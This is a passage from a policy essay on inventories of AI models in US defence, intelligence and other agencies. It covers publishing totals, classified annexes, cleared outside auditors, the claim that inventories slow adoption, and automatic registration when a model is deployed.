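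An agency can also publish totals. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory has 315 entries, 188 of them for active uses, but the department withheld some information for legal and policy reasons (FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*), so readers can't tell how much AI it has in all. A total for a small unit can still reveal something, for instance if a command's count goes from zero to one just before an operation. A yearly total for a whole department would be much safer.

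Putting the sensitive details in a classified annex works well if the public part still contains the main finding. GAO's March 2022 review of the Pentagon's AI inventory was the public version of a sensitive report issued the month before. GAO left out what the Pentagon considered sensitive, but readers still learned that the inventory excluded classified work. By contrast, the public cannot tell from the Defense Intelligence Agency's one-paragraph summary whether its auditors found anything serious. An audited agency will tend to prefer publishing less, so someone else should have a say in what is left out.

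Outside auditors with security clearances could test the full inventory and publish a verdict without publishing the list. The NSA already lets outside accountants examine other sensitive records. In 2025 an independent accounting firm judged the agency's information security program not effective because it scored below 4 out of 5 (NSA OIG (2025)). The firm made 13 findings in five of the six areas it examined. In another audit, an outside firm could not reach an opinion on the NSA's 2024 accounts because the agency couldn't produce enough evidence. The inspector general published these embarrassing results without revealing much that an attacker could use. But outside auditors depend on the records and systems the agency lets them see, and a firm that also sells consulting to the agency may be reluctant to upset it.

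The best arrangement is probably to keep the full entries in their compartments and have cleared outside auditors check the entries against the models on the networks, and the models against the entries. The intelligence and armed services committees would receive the details, and each department would publish its four measures once a year. An enemy who saw a completeness figure of 82% would learn that some models were untracked but not where to find them, and Congress would have a reason to ask why the figure wasn't higher.

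### Whether inventories slow adoption

Many officials will see all this as more paperwork. In NSPM-11, the White House blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The worry is reasonable, because a commander who needs a translation model during an evacuation can't wait a week for a clerk to approve an entry.

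Nobody appears to have published figures on what a model inventory costs a defence or intelligence agency. The best public evidence on delays comes from the Justice Department audit, because the auditors asked FBI and DEA officials what was slowing their adoption of AI. The main administrative barriers were a lack of money and difficulty hiring and keeping technical staff. Old computer systems and poor data were also problems. The auditors did not list keeping an inventory as a barrier, although the FBI had only just begun its own and may not have felt the full burden.

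The auditors warned that changing policies could create a backlog at the FBI's AI Ethics Council. When a project moves beyond research, its team must submit a form to the council, discuss the ethical questions and wait for a vote. The FBI adds the AI use to its inventory after the council approves it, so any delay would come from the approval, and dropping the inventory wouldn't shorten it. FBI officials also complained that suppliers may build AI into products without giving buyers enough technical detail to check it. A good inventory with bills of materials would help buyers do that.

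USDA OIG attributes the missing authorizations to the Department of Agriculture's decision to put AI into use ahead of security and governance controls. The inspectors argue that dealing with security afterwards is much harder and more expensive. They give no figures, but they are probably right, since somebody now has to examine 73 uses that people may already rely on.

An agency can avoid much of the delay by registering models automatically when it deploys them. This could work as follows:

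1. An administrator asks the installation software to start a model.
2. The software computes the hash and looks for a matching version record. If it finds one, it links the new entry to it.
3. It fills in the server, the enclave, the date and the administrator's account.
4. The administrator adds the purpose, the owner and any forbidden uses.
5. The software issues the model's credentials once the minimum fields are complete.

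In an emergency, the software could issue credentials that last 72 hours and let the owner complete the inventory entry later. If nobody completes it in that time, the credentials expire and the model loses its access automatically.

Suppose an office deploys 100 models a year, and each entry takes three hours to write and five days to get through a queue. If automatic registration cuts the writing time to 15 minutes and removes the queue, the office saves 275 hours of work a year and gets each model five days sooner. The shorter wait is probably worth more than the hours saved. These figures are illustrative, since no defence agency seems to have published results from such a system.

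The Department of Agriculture promised a simpler check by 30 June 2026. Staff buying any information technology would fill in a checklist to identify AI and confirm that its use was in the inventory. The chief AI officer or a delegate would then approve or reject the checklist. This should catch many purchased products, but it would miss free downloads and AI features added in later updates. Having a person approve every checklist could also create the kind of queue that critics fear.

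Automatic registration also misses some models, because it covers only those that people install with the official software. Copying a file of weights to a workstation and running it by hand does not create an entry.
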